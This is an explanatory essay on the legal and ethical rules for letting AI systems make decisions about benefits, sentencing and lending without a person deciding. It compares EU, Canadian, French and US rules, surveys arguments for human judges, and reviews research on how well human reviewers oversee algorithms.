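An official would read the neurologist's report on the warehouse worker and record whether her condition substantially limits her ability to work. Software would then check her age and contributions, calculate the amount and issue the decision. Finnish law treats this as an automated decision, although a person has made the only difficult judgment. The agency gives up the part of the proposal that would have saved the most time, but it can still shorten the wait for everyone whose medical assessment is complete.

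In June 2018, France's Constitutional Council, which reviews legislation, upheld a law that let public authorities base individual decisions on an algorithm alone. It did so because of the guarantees in the law. The authority must state that it used an algorithm and explain its main features on request, and it may not decide by algorithm alone if secrecy rules prevent that explanation. The law also excluded sensitive data, so a French agency could not leave the warehouse worker's application to the system, even if the legal test were simple and the system good.

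In the same ruling, the Constitutional Council concluded that an authority may not rely solely on a self-learning algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation. This is because the authority must control the system and its changes well enough to explain to the person concerned, in detail and in an intelligible form, how the system was applied to her.

This does not seem to rule out all machine learning, though commentators sometimes read it that way. An agency could train a model on past decisions, freeze it so that it cannot revise its own rules, and validate each later version before using it. The agency could still fail in its duty to explain, because an official may know exactly which version refused an application without knowing why.

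An institution can also get around any criterion that depends on whether a decision involves discretion by rewriting the rule. Suppose the agency finds that "substantially limits her ability to work" leaves too much to judgment, and replaces it with a requirement of at least 26 weeks of certified sick leave in the past year. The new rule involves no discretion, so a few lines of code can apply it and an examiner can check them. The warehouse worker has only 19 weeks because she worked through relapses to keep her wages, so the system refuses her, and under the new rule that refusal is correct.

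Whether it is legitimate to narrow a rule to make it easier to automate depends on who narrows it. A legislature may decide that a clear threshold justifies harsh results in some cases, and voters can object. An agency that narrows a statutory test through an internal guideline removes a judgment that the legislature provided for the claimant's benefit. English courts call this fettering a discretion and can quash the resulting decisions. The examiner should compare the coded rule with the statute and ask for the date and author of every change that made the rule easier to automate.

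### Impact level: Canada

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board issued for federal departments and revised in June 2025, sets stricter requirements for decisions with more severe consequences. Before a department uses a system to make or support administrative decisions, it fills in the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire of about a hundred questions, and publishes the result.

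Most of the questions measure risk. They cover the project, the algorithm, the data, the kind of decision, and the likely effects on people's rights, health and economic interests, including how long those effects will last and whether they are reversible. The points for each answer add up to the raw impact score. A second set covers mitigation, such as consultation, data quality checks and procedures for appeal. If the department gets at least 80 percent of the available mitigation points, the tool deducts 15 percent from the raw impact score. The resulting score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the level.

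| Level | Score | Expected effects | Peer review | Who may decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 25% | Little or none, reversible and brief | None | The system |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, likely reversible and short-term | At least one qualified expert | The system |
| III | 51–75% | High, difficult to reverse and ongoing | At least one qualified expert | A person makes the final decision |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high, irreversible and perpetual | At least two qualified experts | A person makes the final decision |

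The expert may come from, for example, a university, another government institution or a specialist firm. The department publishes the review or a plain-language summary before using the system. The requirements for explanation, testing and staff training also increase with the level, but the boundary between levels II and III matters most for an institution that wants to remove human review.

Disability benefit seems to belong at level III, because a refusal affects the health and income of someone who is already vulnerable and may last for years. If the department's answers produce a raw score of 56 percent and it earns 75 percent of the mitigation points, the score stays at 56 percent and a person must make the final decision. If the department improves its consultation and paperwork enough to earn 82 percent of the mitigation points, the score falls to 47.6 percent. That puts the system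 at level II, where it may refuse applicants by itself, even though a refusal affects them as much as before.

The reduction can have this effect only on raw scores from 51 to about 58 percent, but departments have the most reason to argue about systems in that range. The reasoning behind the reduction has some merit. Good appeal procedures reduce the harm from wrong refusals because the agency corrects more of them. Consulting another department's lawyers probably doesn't reduce that harm, yet both measures earn points.

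The score also depends on who fills in the form. One official may reasonably call a refusal "likely reversible" because the applicant can appeal, while another may reasonably call it "difficult to reverse" because she will lose her flat during the nine months an appeal takes. The official who answers usually works for the department that wants the system, and peer reviewers may look mainly at the technology. Publishing the answers helps because a disability organisation, for example, can dispute them. An examiner can do more by giving the questionnaire to two people outside the project, without showing them the department's answers. If their scores fall on different sides of 50 percent, the department should not treat the lower score as settled.

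### Systems that may approve but not refuse

Several US states let software approve a request but not refuse it, mostly in rules for health insurers that decide whether to pay for treatment. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, bars an insurer's AI tool from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may decide that a treatment is unnecessary. Texas passed a law in 2025 that bars the firms reviewing treatment requests from using an automated system to make an adverse determination, "wholly or partly".

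Canada's immigration department has worked in a similar way without a law requiring it. Its software sorts visitor visa applications and can find that a straightforward applicant meets the eligibility requirements. Officers decide the rest and make every refusal.

The asymmetry makes sense where one side can bear mistakes more easily than the other. An insurer that wrongly pays for a scan loses some money, but a patient wrongly denied one may die. Under such a rule, the benefits agency's system could grant the warehouse worker's application the day she sends it, and would otherwise pass it to an official. Most applicants with strong claims would be better off than they are now.

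Automatic approval can also harm the person who receives it. Suppose the system grants a claimant disability benefit, and 14 months later the agency finds that she had paid contributions for four years and ten months, two months short of the requirement. The agency asks her to repay 12,600 euros, but she has spent the money and might have stayed in part-time work had she known she did not qualify. An approval can harm other people too, for example when a system renews the driving licence of someone who can no longer see well. The rule suits disability benefit only if the agency bears the cost of its mistaken approvals, for instance by waiving repayment when the claimant told the truth.

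An approval can also be a partial refusal. A system that awards 500 euros a month to someone entitled to 900 has approved her application but refused her 400 euros. California's rule for health care addresses this by covering modifications as well as denials. It also covers delays, which is just as important because a system that is not allowed to refuse an application can still leave it in a queue.

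The officials who handle that queue also need monitoring. If the system immediately grants 6,000 of 10,000 applications, the officials know that it would not grant the other 4,000, and they may start to treat each one as a probable refusal. If they refuse nearly all 4,000 without weighing the evidence, the system has in effect decided, as in the SCHUFA case. The examiner can plant test cases in this queue too, using applications that the system would have granted.

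### A ban for one kind of decision: California's SB 947

On 30 September 2026 California's governor signed SB 947, which bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss workers. The governor had vetoed a broader bill, SB 7, a year earlier, objecting that its notice requirements would apply to businesses using even the most innocuous tools.

Naming a decision in the statute avoids several difficulties with the other criteria. Nobody has to score the impact of a dismissal or work out whether the employer had discretion, and an employer can see from the name of the decision that the law applies. The legislature could also address one particular harm, the loss of a job, without finding a formula that also suited loans, visas and parking permits.

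The drafter of a ban like this has to define what counts as the named decision. A warehouse company could use software to cut a worker's shifts from 40 hours a week to four, and she would probably leave without being dismissed. A general test of significant effects, like the one in Article 22, covers such a cut more easily. And because the ban applies only when the employer relies on the system alone, the employer may respond by having a manager sign the dismissals, which again raises the question of whether the manager decides anything.

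SB 947 would protect the warehouse worker if her employer's software had dismissed her for slow work caused by her illness, but it does not cover her application for benefit, which falls under other rules. An examiner should not treat that gap as permission to automate the benefit decision.

### The benefit application under all six criteria

The table shows what would happen to the agency's proposal in each case. The three countries that restrict automation in public administration have separate rows because their rules lead to different results.

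| Rule | May the system decide her application alone? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Only if a statute authorises it | She has no contract with the agency, and it uses health data |
| UK Act | Yes, if the agency meets the stricter conditions | It uses health data |
| Germany's Social Code | Only if her case gives no reason to involve an official | The medical evidence needs individual attention |
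| Finland | Only after an official has assessed her condition | One part of the test needs case-by-case consideration |
| France | No | It uses health data |
| Canada's Directive | No at level III, yes at level II | The score depends on the department's answers |
| Approve but not refuse | It may grant, but a person must refuse | The outcome goes against her |
| SB 947 | The law does not apply | This is not discipline or dismissal |

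The reasons matter more than the answers because they show which changes to a proposal would alter the result. Suppose the agency wanted to automate child benefit instead, which it pays at a fixed rate to every resident parent of a child under 18. The agency would no longer need health data, so the UK's general permission would apply and the French exclusion would not. The conditions require little judgment, so Germany and Finland would have much less reason to require an official. In Canada the score would probably drop. An EU agency would still need a statute, and a rule that lets the system approve but not refuse would still require a person to make any refusal, even one based only on the child having turned 18.

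More than one of these rules can apply to the same decision. A French agency has to satisfy both the GDPR and French law, so it must follow whichever is stricter. A Canadian department cannot automate a decision that its statute reserves for a named official, even if the decision has a low impact score. The examiner should list every rule that covers the decision and apply the strictest.

The project may still be possible if the law does not allow the whole decision to be automated. The agency could have an official assess the medical evidence, let software issue the award when the other conditions are met, and send every likely refusal back to the official. This would fit the Finnish rule and most other rules that let software approve claims but not refuse them. In the EU, the agency should still look for a statute that authorises the process if the software's part amounts to a solely automated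 decision, because Article 22 also covers favourable decisions.

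## Reasons for a human decision-maker that accuracy does not answer

People may object to a system making decisions even if the law allows it and the system makes fewer mistakes than the staff. Some of their objections are about mistakes, and a more accurate system would answer them. Others would hold even if the system made no mistakes, so the examiner cannot settle them with a trial.

Suppose a court has convicted a 24-year-old man of burgling a house, and the law allows a sentence of one to four years. An AI system trained on twenty years of burglary cases proposes more consistent sentences than the judges do and predicts reoffending more accurately. Should the court let it sentence him?

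### A judge who could be judged

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, think it should not. Their argument is roughly this:

1. In a democracy, certain judgments, above all criminal ones, are legitimate only if the judge and the person judged could change places.
2. Nobody can try or imprison an AI system, so it could never change places with the burglar.
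3. The system therefore should not judge him, however good its judgments are.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's main example is the criminal jury, whose members live under the same law as the defendant and could one day be in his position. They consider this one of the best reasons to keep juries, though they don't claim that juries arose because of it. They add, half in jest, that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants.

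The best reply, in Ebrahimi Afrouzi's *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* (2023), argues that the ability of judge and defendant to change places matters for the ends it serves, and that a legal system with AI judges might achieve those ends in other ways. One such end could be restraint. A judge who could go to prison has a reason not to impose four years lightly, but so do the legislators who would set the limits for an AI judge, since the criminal law applies to them too.

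A human decision-maker may serve ends other than restraint. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez argue in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023) that a judge who could change places with the defendant can show mercy, which a humane legal system needs and nobody can automate even in principle. If a programmer tells the system to take six months off the sentence of anyone who cares for a sick parent, the reduction becomes a rule, and a burglar who cares for one can claim it as his due. A judge shows mercy when she could rightly impose the full sentence and decides not to.

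This account of mercy seems right, but defendants may not receive mercy equally. Coglianese and Lai cite research showing that judges' sentences vary systematically with the defendant's race. A court that keeps human judges for the sake of mercy should check who receives it. The argument is also much weaker outside criminal punishment, because decisions such as calculating child benefit rarely call for mercy.

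### Facts that no category foresaw

Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, defends human judgment for the sake of individual justice, the idea that each case deserves assessment on its own merits, without comparison to earlier cases or generalisation from them. Applied to the burglar, the argument is:

1. The court owes him an assessment of his own case on its merits.
2. The system can assess him only by generalising from other cases.
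3. Only a person can give him what the court owes him.

Suppose a defendant broke into his former foster home to retrieve photographs of his dead brother. The AI system records a burglary of low-value goods and proposes a 14-month sentence, the same sentence a thoughtful judge would have chosen. On this argument, he still has grounds for complaint because nobody considered why he did it.

Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue in the *Fordham Law Review* that automated decisions often rely so heavily on quantifiable data that the nature of the decision changes. For example, a judge might consider how much a burglar is to blame, but a model trained on reconvictions can only estimate how often people with similar records offend again.

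One reply to Binns is that people generalise too. A judge who understands the burglar's grief has probably learned about grief from other people. A system built on a language model can also read the burglar's letter about the photographs, even though no form has a field for them. That would prevent many of the absurd results that rigid forms produce, but it would not satisfy someone who thinks that generalising from earlier cases, however subtly, is the wrong way to treat a defendant.

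*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) takes a position between these two and proposes judging a data-driven rule by individualization, uncertainty and harm. If 60 percent of people with the burglar's record offend again, 40 percent do not, and the data may not show which group he belongs to. A court should hesitate to add a year to his sentence on that basis, whereas a shop could reasonably use an equally uncertain prediction to choose which advertisements to show him. This approach gives an institution a reason to send a case to a person when the prediction is uncertain and a mistake would do serious harm, but it does not always require a person to decide.

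### Someone who can answer for the decision

The burglar can also demand reasons. The argument from reasons to a human judge needs more steps than it first appears to:

1. A court that imprisons someone owes him reasons.
2. Whoever gives the reasons must be able to defend them under questioning, and must take responsibility if they turn out to be bad.
3. An AI system can produce an explanation but cannot take responsibility for it.
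4. A person must therefore make the decision.

*When is automated decision making legitimate?* supports the concern about responsibility, noting that software can make a decision seem to come from no one and that people may find it easier to dispute a decision when they can identify who made it. The chapter also uses Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman's distinction between inconsistent decisions and decisions that have no good basis. A coach who always picks runners by the colour of their sneakers is consistent, but his choices are still arbitrary. Automation can remove inconsistency while leaving a bad rule in place, so somebody has to answer for the rule.

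But the premises show only that a person must answer for the decision, and she can do that without having made it. For example, the head of a parking department can answer for thousands of fines she has never seen. She can tell a driver that he was in a loading bay at 10:14, that the rule forbids parking there before noon, and that lorries would otherwise block the street.

This works because the reason for the rule is also the reason for the fine. The burglar wants to know why he got three years instead of two. A court official could explain why the court bought the system and how it performed in tests, but neither explains the extra year. Someone can answer for an automated decision only if she can find out what produced it and defend that.

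### Power given to an office

The last of the four arguments concerns authority more than the quality of the decision:

1. The legislature gave the power to sentence to judges.
2. Judges may hand that power to others only as far as the law allows.
3. No law allows them to hand it to an AI system.
4. A sentence that the system imposes therefore has no authority.

Cary Coglianese and David Lehr have argued since 2017 that automated administration can fit within existing US public law, and Coglianese and Lai restate the case. American courts require Congress to supply an "intelligible principle" when it delegates lawmaking power, and the Supreme Court has accepted one as vague as "public interest, convenience, and necessity". A machine learning system needs a goal stated with mathematical precision, so delegating to one should easily meet this requirement. Courts are also wary of delegation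 to private bodies, which may serve their own interests, but an algorithm optimizes for the objective its operators set. Coglianese and Lai conclude that automated systems may be more accountable and faithful than human officials, provided that the operators act responsibly and the government oversees them.

This argument is persuasive about doctrine, but even a precise goal may be set by the wrong person. Suppose a statute tells judges to consider both public safety and rehabilitation. To build the system, someone must decide how many months of imprisonment are worth imposing to prevent one burglary. A contractor who chooses five months has made sentencing policy. The objection is much weaker if the legislature chooses the number itself and openly authorises the system.

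A constitution may still reserve some decisions for people. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, points out that if the US right to a jury trial prevents a judge from replacing the jury, it should prevent a machine from doing so too. He also discusses a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that a judge may consider a risk score but may not treat it as the "determinative factor" in deciding whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community.

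### The case for better machines

Huq rejects a general right to a human decision because he finds that none of four possible grounds supports it. The grounds are overall accuracy, a person's interest in taking part and giving reasons, the lack of individual consideration or reasoned judgment, and harmful effects on society, particularly on who holds power. Because people design and train these systems, he thinks a claim to a human decision is really about when a person takes part.

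His alternative is a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* summarises the reasoning: people also make errors, and unless machine errors are harder to correct than human ones, a right to a human decision could keep a worse process in place and block improvements.

Huq tests his view on a case that seems to count against it. Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, failed an automated background check and could not get federal housing assistance until "one conscientious human being" looked into the result and found it was wrong. The employee's review was valuable, but Taylor was lucky to get it. A more accurate check would also have helped applicants whose files went to someone less conscientious.

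Human judgment is uneven in ordinary cases too. Coglianese and Lai report that decisions on US disability benefits vary markedly between officials, and that tired people react more slowly and forget more. Having several officials decide together doesn't reliably help, because groups tend to exaggerate biases their members share. Officials can also be unable to say what influenced their decisions. An agency may be able to correct a fault in an algorithm for everyone, which is easier than retraining hundreds of staff.

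Langford (2020) asks critics of automation to weigh human failures against those of machines. Solove and Matsumi argue that human flaws do not justify handing decisions to machines, because decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle and may never be. Both positions are defensible. Human failings are a good reason not to assume that people decide better, but they do not show that a machine can do the part of the job that requires moral judgment.

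"Well-calibrated" also needs some explanation. In statistics, a risk score is calibrated if the predicted risks match what happens. Of the people who receive a score of *p*, a share *p* should go on to offend:

P(offends again | score = *p*) = *p*

This is a modest requirement. If 30 percent of burglars offend again, a tool that gives every burglar a score of 30 percent is perfectly calibrated but does not help the court distinguish between them. Huq's right also includes due process, privacy and equality, but an institution would have to spell out what each requires. Even a highly accurate score would not establish how much punishment a burglar deserves.

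Huq accepts this limit. He would not use machines where nothing measurable tracks what the decision-maker cares about, as may be true of performance in some jobs, or where the decision involves "ethical or otherwise morally charged judgments". *The Right to a Human Regulator?*, in the Yale Journal on Regulation, interprets him as finding no intrinsic moral objection to automation, only technical and practical limits. But his exclusion of morally charged judgments is hard to describe as merely technical, and it could leave much of sentencing to judges. He is therefore closer to Brennan-Marquez and Henderson than his article's title suggests, since he denies a general right to a human decision and they defend human judgment only in certain areas.

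### What 777 people preferred

Members of the public often prefer a human decision-maker, but their reasons don't always match the philosophers'. For *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026) surveyed 777 people in the United States through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. They randomly assigned each participant a scenario about medical insurance, hiring, prison sentencing or mortgages. Participants rated human and automated decision-making on a five-point scale, explained their ratings, and then chose between competing goals such as fairness and accuracy.

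| Scenario | Found human decisions acceptable | Found automated decisions acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 75.8% | 44.3% |
| Mortgage | 72.5% | 46.2% |
| Prison sentence | 45.7% | 32.9% |
| Medical insurance | 49% | 48% |

The preference for people was statistically significant in every scenario except insurance, but its size varied. Bosri and colleagues measured it with the rank-biserial correlation, which is 0 when the ratings favour neither side and 1 when every difference favours people. The correlation was 0.59 for mortgages and 0.57 for hiring, both large effects, but only 0.17 for prison.

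Participants valued people's ability to consider more than the numbers. One noted that immigrants and gig workers may not have a long credit history, and another wrote the sentence about prison that became the paper's title. Participants also worried that an automated decision would be hard to understand or appeal. But they recognised that prejudice, bad moods and pressure to meet quotas can affect human decisions. Some trusted machines for doubtful reasons. For example, one participant wrote that the system "is not racist".

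The prison result is weak evidence about judges, because in the study's scenario a company sets the sentence, using another company's estimate of the risk of reoffending. Some participants may have objected to a company sentencing anyone. The scenarios were also hypothetical, and 12 percent of participants said they worked in machine learning, surely a larger share than in the general population. Most importantly here, the researchers did not vary the accuracy of the people or the systems when comparing them, so a participant who preferred a loan officer may simply have expected her to make fewer mistakes.

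*Algorithmically Controlled Automated Decision-Making and Societal Acceptability* (Grange, 2022) reviews earlier research and finds no clear general preference for human decision-makers either. In one study it cites, people considered algorithms as fair as humans for mechanical tasks but less fair for tasks that needed human judgment.

Preferences may also depend on wording. When Bosri and colleagues asked about fairness and accuracy in the prison scenario, 80 percent of participants chose the more accurate options, even though these moderately or strongly favoured brunettes. Some explained that favouring one group is better than marginalising another. The researchers point out that the two have much the same consequences, and that the word "favouring" may have influenced the answers.

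A public preference for human decisions can justify offering people a choice when they bear the consequences themselves. If a mortgage applicant would rather wait two weeks for a loan officer, the bank has little reason to refuse her. A legislature may also reserve a decision for people because voters want it to. But a preference doesn't show that human decisions are better, and it cannot by itself justify imposing worse decisions on others. In 2018 Flint, Michigan, gave up a highly effective machine learning tool for locating defective water pipes. Huq reports that the city did so under community pressure and went back to having people choose, and that they found defective pipes far less often. Residents whose defective pipes stayed in the ground bore the consequences even if they had never objected to the tool.

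### A parking fine, a custody order and a prison sentence

To sort these objections, the examiner can put two questions to each:

1. Would the objection disappear if the system made fewer mistakes?
2. Would it disappear if the person affected could ask someone with the power to change the outcome to reconsider the case before it did serious harm?

If both answers are no, the objection is a reason for a person to decide first. Objections about authority are an exception, because the remedy is usually a statute.

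An appeal shows that someone is willing to listen, but it doesn't always make decisions more accurate. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?* describes a hypothetical case in which mostly wealthy parents appeal against low grades that their children deserved, and flawed human reviewers raise some of them. If a system gets 50 of 1,000 grades wrong, and reviewers correct five of those but raise 30 that were correct, there are then 75 wrong grades. The institution therefore has to check the system's overall performance as well as hear individual complaints.

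| Objection | Parking fine | Custody order | Prison sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system makes mistakes | Better performance answers it | Nobody can measure performance well enough | Better performance answers it for predictions of reoffending |
| Nobody considered the unusual facts | An appeal answers it | It remains | It remains |
| Nobody can answer for the decision | An appeal answers it | It remains | It remains |
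| The decision-maker could never be judged or show mercy | An appeal answers it | It has less force, since the order is not a punishment | It remains |
| Nobody gave the system this power | A statute answers it | A statute answers it, unless the constitution reserves the decision | A statute answers it, unless the constitution reserves the decision |

A camera system fines a driver 60 euros for stopping in a loading bay. If it misread her number plate, the council needs a more accurate camera. If she stopped because her passenger was having a seizure, an official can cancel the fine on appeal, and she has lost little in the meantime. The council should not collect the money until it has decided her appeal, or charge her more for appealing. If the council meets those conditions, none of the objections requires a person to approve each fine.

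When two parents separate, a court may have to decide where their seven-year-old daughter will live. No single measurement shows what is good for her, and the court will never see how she would have done in the other home, so nobody can establish that an AI system decides better. An appeal may also come too late, because after nine months she has a new school and friends, and the appeal judge may leave her where she is even if the original order was wrong. A judge should therefore decide where she lives, though software could safely calculate the maintenance payments using a published formula.

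A burglar's prison sentence depends partly on whether he is likely to offend again, and a system may predict this better than a judge. But how much punishment he deserves and whether to show him mercy are moral questions that better predictions do not answer. An ordinary appeal comes too late if he has already spent eight months in prison. The court could postpone the sentence until a judge had considered the whole case afresh, but then the judge would be deciding and the system only proposing a sentence. The judge may use the system's prediction, but she should decide the sentence herself.

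## Comparing the system with the human review it would replace

Even when no objection of principle requires a person to decide first, human review might still produce better decisions. Suppose a bank's loan officers decide 10,000 applications a year. An AI system recommends an outcome for each one, and an officer reads the file and approves or refuses the loan. The bank proposes to let the system decide alone. The examiner needs to know how many of the system's mistakes the officers correct and how many new ones they add, but laws that require human review rarely require anyone to measure this.

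### What Article 14 asks of a reviewer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act describes the human oversight that a high-risk system must allow. Systems that assess people's credit are high-risk, so the article would cover the bank. The provider, meaning the company that supplies the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the overseers must be able to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

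- (a) Understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults and unexpected results. A loan officer should know, for instance, that the system learned from very few self-employed applicants.
- (b) Remain aware that people tend to rely too much on a system's output, a tendency known as automation bias.
- (c) Interpret the output correctly, so that the officer knows what a score of 540 means.
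- (d) Decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
- (e) Intervene in the system's operation, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it safely to a halt.

None of these clauses requires an officer to approve each loan before the decision takes effect. Article 14 requires prior confirmation only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. That rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. A bank could therefore probably satisfy the article's wording with a supervisor who watches the system and can stop it.

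An examiner could check most of the five abilities by reading the manual and sitting at the officer's desk. These abilities equip the officer to correct the system, but she could have all five and still miss every mistake. A regulator might read "effectively" as a demand for results, although the article names no result that an overseer must achieve. Oversight is meant particularly for risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists data governance, accuracy and cybersecurity among those requirements. The officer would therefore have to notice problems that the provider's engineers had failed to remove.

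Awareness of automation bias is especially hard to enforce. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act focuses on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but the bank decides whether the officer has one minute or six to review a file.

Article 14 does not bind the bank yet. The National Law Review reports that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for credit and employment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for high-risk AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Systems already on the market get a grace period, and the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that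 the amendment clarified its scope. Those intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply, according to the *EU AI Act Timeline 2026 R2* (2026) of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank.

### Green's survey of oversight rules

Rules of this kind were common before the AI Act. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, fourteen stressed human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input. He concluded that most research contradicted their shared assumption that people can oversee algorithms reliably.

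Some of his evidence concerns officials at work. London police who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several US jurisdictions often overrode algorithmic advice, typically to detain defendants the algorithm had recommended releasing. The usual remedies did little in the studies he reviewed. Training reduced automation bias but didn't eliminate it, and explanations sometimes made people trust wrong recommendations more.

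Green's explanation for this is persuasive. An agency buys an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to check its predictions, which can be harder than making their own. Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, added that an institution with enough people to review every decision properly would not need automation. But that is true only if the institution wanted to save labour, and a bank might also use a system to help its officers make fewer mistakes.

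Oversight rules can also make a bad system easier to adopt. Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, though he had admitted the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green thinks the chief and the vendors, who chose to deploy such a system, were more responsible than the detective.

Green proposes that an agency justify both an algorithm and its human oversight before using either. The agency would first have to show in writing that the use crosses no red line, that the decision does not require too much discretion, and that the algorithm is trustworthy for the task. If people will oversee the algorithm, the agency must also show that they are able to do so. Green suggests testing people and the algorithm together in a laboratory, first with members of the public, which is quick and cheap, and then with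 the practitioners who would use it. The agency should also plan to monitor the reviewers after adoption. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the written justification. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, city departments already need the City Council's approval to use surveillance technology.

Green found no policy that required testing people and the algorithm together before deployment. He would presume human oversight ineffective until an agency proved otherwise. The examiner can adopt that presumption, but evidence that human reviewers perform poorly does not show that the AI system performs well. Green rejects simply removing oversight. He would let an algorithm decide alone, or nearly alone, only where the decision needs little discretion and testing has shown that the algorithm is trustworthy.

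### What people add to a system's decisions

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments on people working with AI. It measured differences with Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, with a correction for small samples. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.23, 95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

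*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that combining people with an AI produced better results than either alone when the people were better to begin with (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding people made its results worse (*g* = −0.54).

The averages also hide differences by task and year. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found losses when people made decisions, gains when they created content, and no overall effect in studies from 2022 and 2023. Most of the experiments also used older, non-generative AI.

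An update from the same research group, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), suggests that the pattern holds with newer models. People with AI again did better than people alone, with a *g* of 0.53 across 1,955 results. The combination had a *g* of −0.35 against the better of the two working alone, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18. If scores follow a bell curve, the average combination scored at about the 36th percentile of the better of the two working alone. The results varied widely between experiments, so the average does not predict the result at a particular bank. Few of the experiments measured how the AI did by itself, which an examiner needs to know, so the comparison with AI alone rests on only 171 results.

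Reviewers can make mistakes by following a bad recommendation. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* recounts an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80 percent to between 20 and 45 percent. More experienced radiologists were affected less, but they were still affected. In another experiment, recruiters with a high-quality AI read CVs less carefully and performed worse than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect. Improving a system may therefore make human review of it worse, so a bank that upgrades its system cannot assume that its officers will still catch the errors they caught before.

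They can also reject a good one. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested both failures with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The researchers first had 528 members of the public add up numbers against the clock and decide how much of a loan to pay back, then trained AI models to predict who would do well. A "generic" version used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, while a "fair" version left both out. Each professional then saw twelve pairs of these participants and chose one from each pair, either alone or with one of the AI versions. The professionals earned money according to how a chosen participant had performed.

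The professionals were as likely to follow the generic version as the fair one, although the researchers had warned them that the generic version might lead them to discriminate. They had favoured women without AI, but with the generic version they discriminated against women and Italians. With the fair version, the gender bias disappeared but the nationality bias remained.

The professionals didn't follow either version of the AI closely. Even when it graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice, and those with AI earned no more than those without. The Commission's own summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The task was artificial, and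 it paid the professionals for choosing high performers, which gave them a reason to follow a discriminatory model that predicted performance well. But real recruiters have a similar reason. In follow-up interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness.

### Reviewers who did better

Some studies of officials at work are more favourable to human review. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers use a risk score to decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which the gap between the selection rates for Black and white children was 20 percent under the algorithm alone and 9 percent when these workers made the decisions. In another study of child welfare screening, workers were less likely to follow the score when it misestimated the risk,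 even though they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it. Oversight rules are meant to produce this behaviour. A smaller racial gap does not by itself show that workers found the children in danger, but the second study suggests that workers could tell good scores from bad ones.

Judges in Kentucky had the opposite effect. After a reform set a default bail decision based on risk scores, they overrode the default in favour of harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. The two places gave their officials similar powers, so an examiner could not have told from the law alone which officials were helping.

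Lee and colleagues also ran an experiment at a selective US university in the 2021–22 admissions cycle. They built two models that were about equally accurate overall but placed more than 70 percent of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For each of 19,545 applications, they chose at random which model's score the admissions officer would see. A more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission.

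These officers were not rubber-stamping the scores. But the experiment tested whether the scores swayed them and did not measure whether their decisions were right. The result would have been the same if they had ignored the scores. The university also used the scores as a rough guide with no cut-off, so its officers had less to defer to than a loan officer whose screen recommends a refusal.

### The choice of comparator

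The *comparator* is the decision process that the examiner judges the system against. Suppose the bank has senior staff determine the correct outcome, under its lending policy, for each of a year's 10,000 applications. Officers working alone get 8 percent wrong, the system alone gets 5 percent wrong, and officers who see the system's recommendation get 4 percent wrong. These error rates are invented.

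| Comparator | Its wrong decisions | The system's wrong decisions | Verdict on the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers alone | 800 | 500 | Better by 300 |
| Officers with the system | 400 | 500 | Worse by 100 |
| Fixed target of 6 percent | 600 | 500 | Meets the target |
| Fixed target of 3 percent | 300 | 500 | Misses the target |

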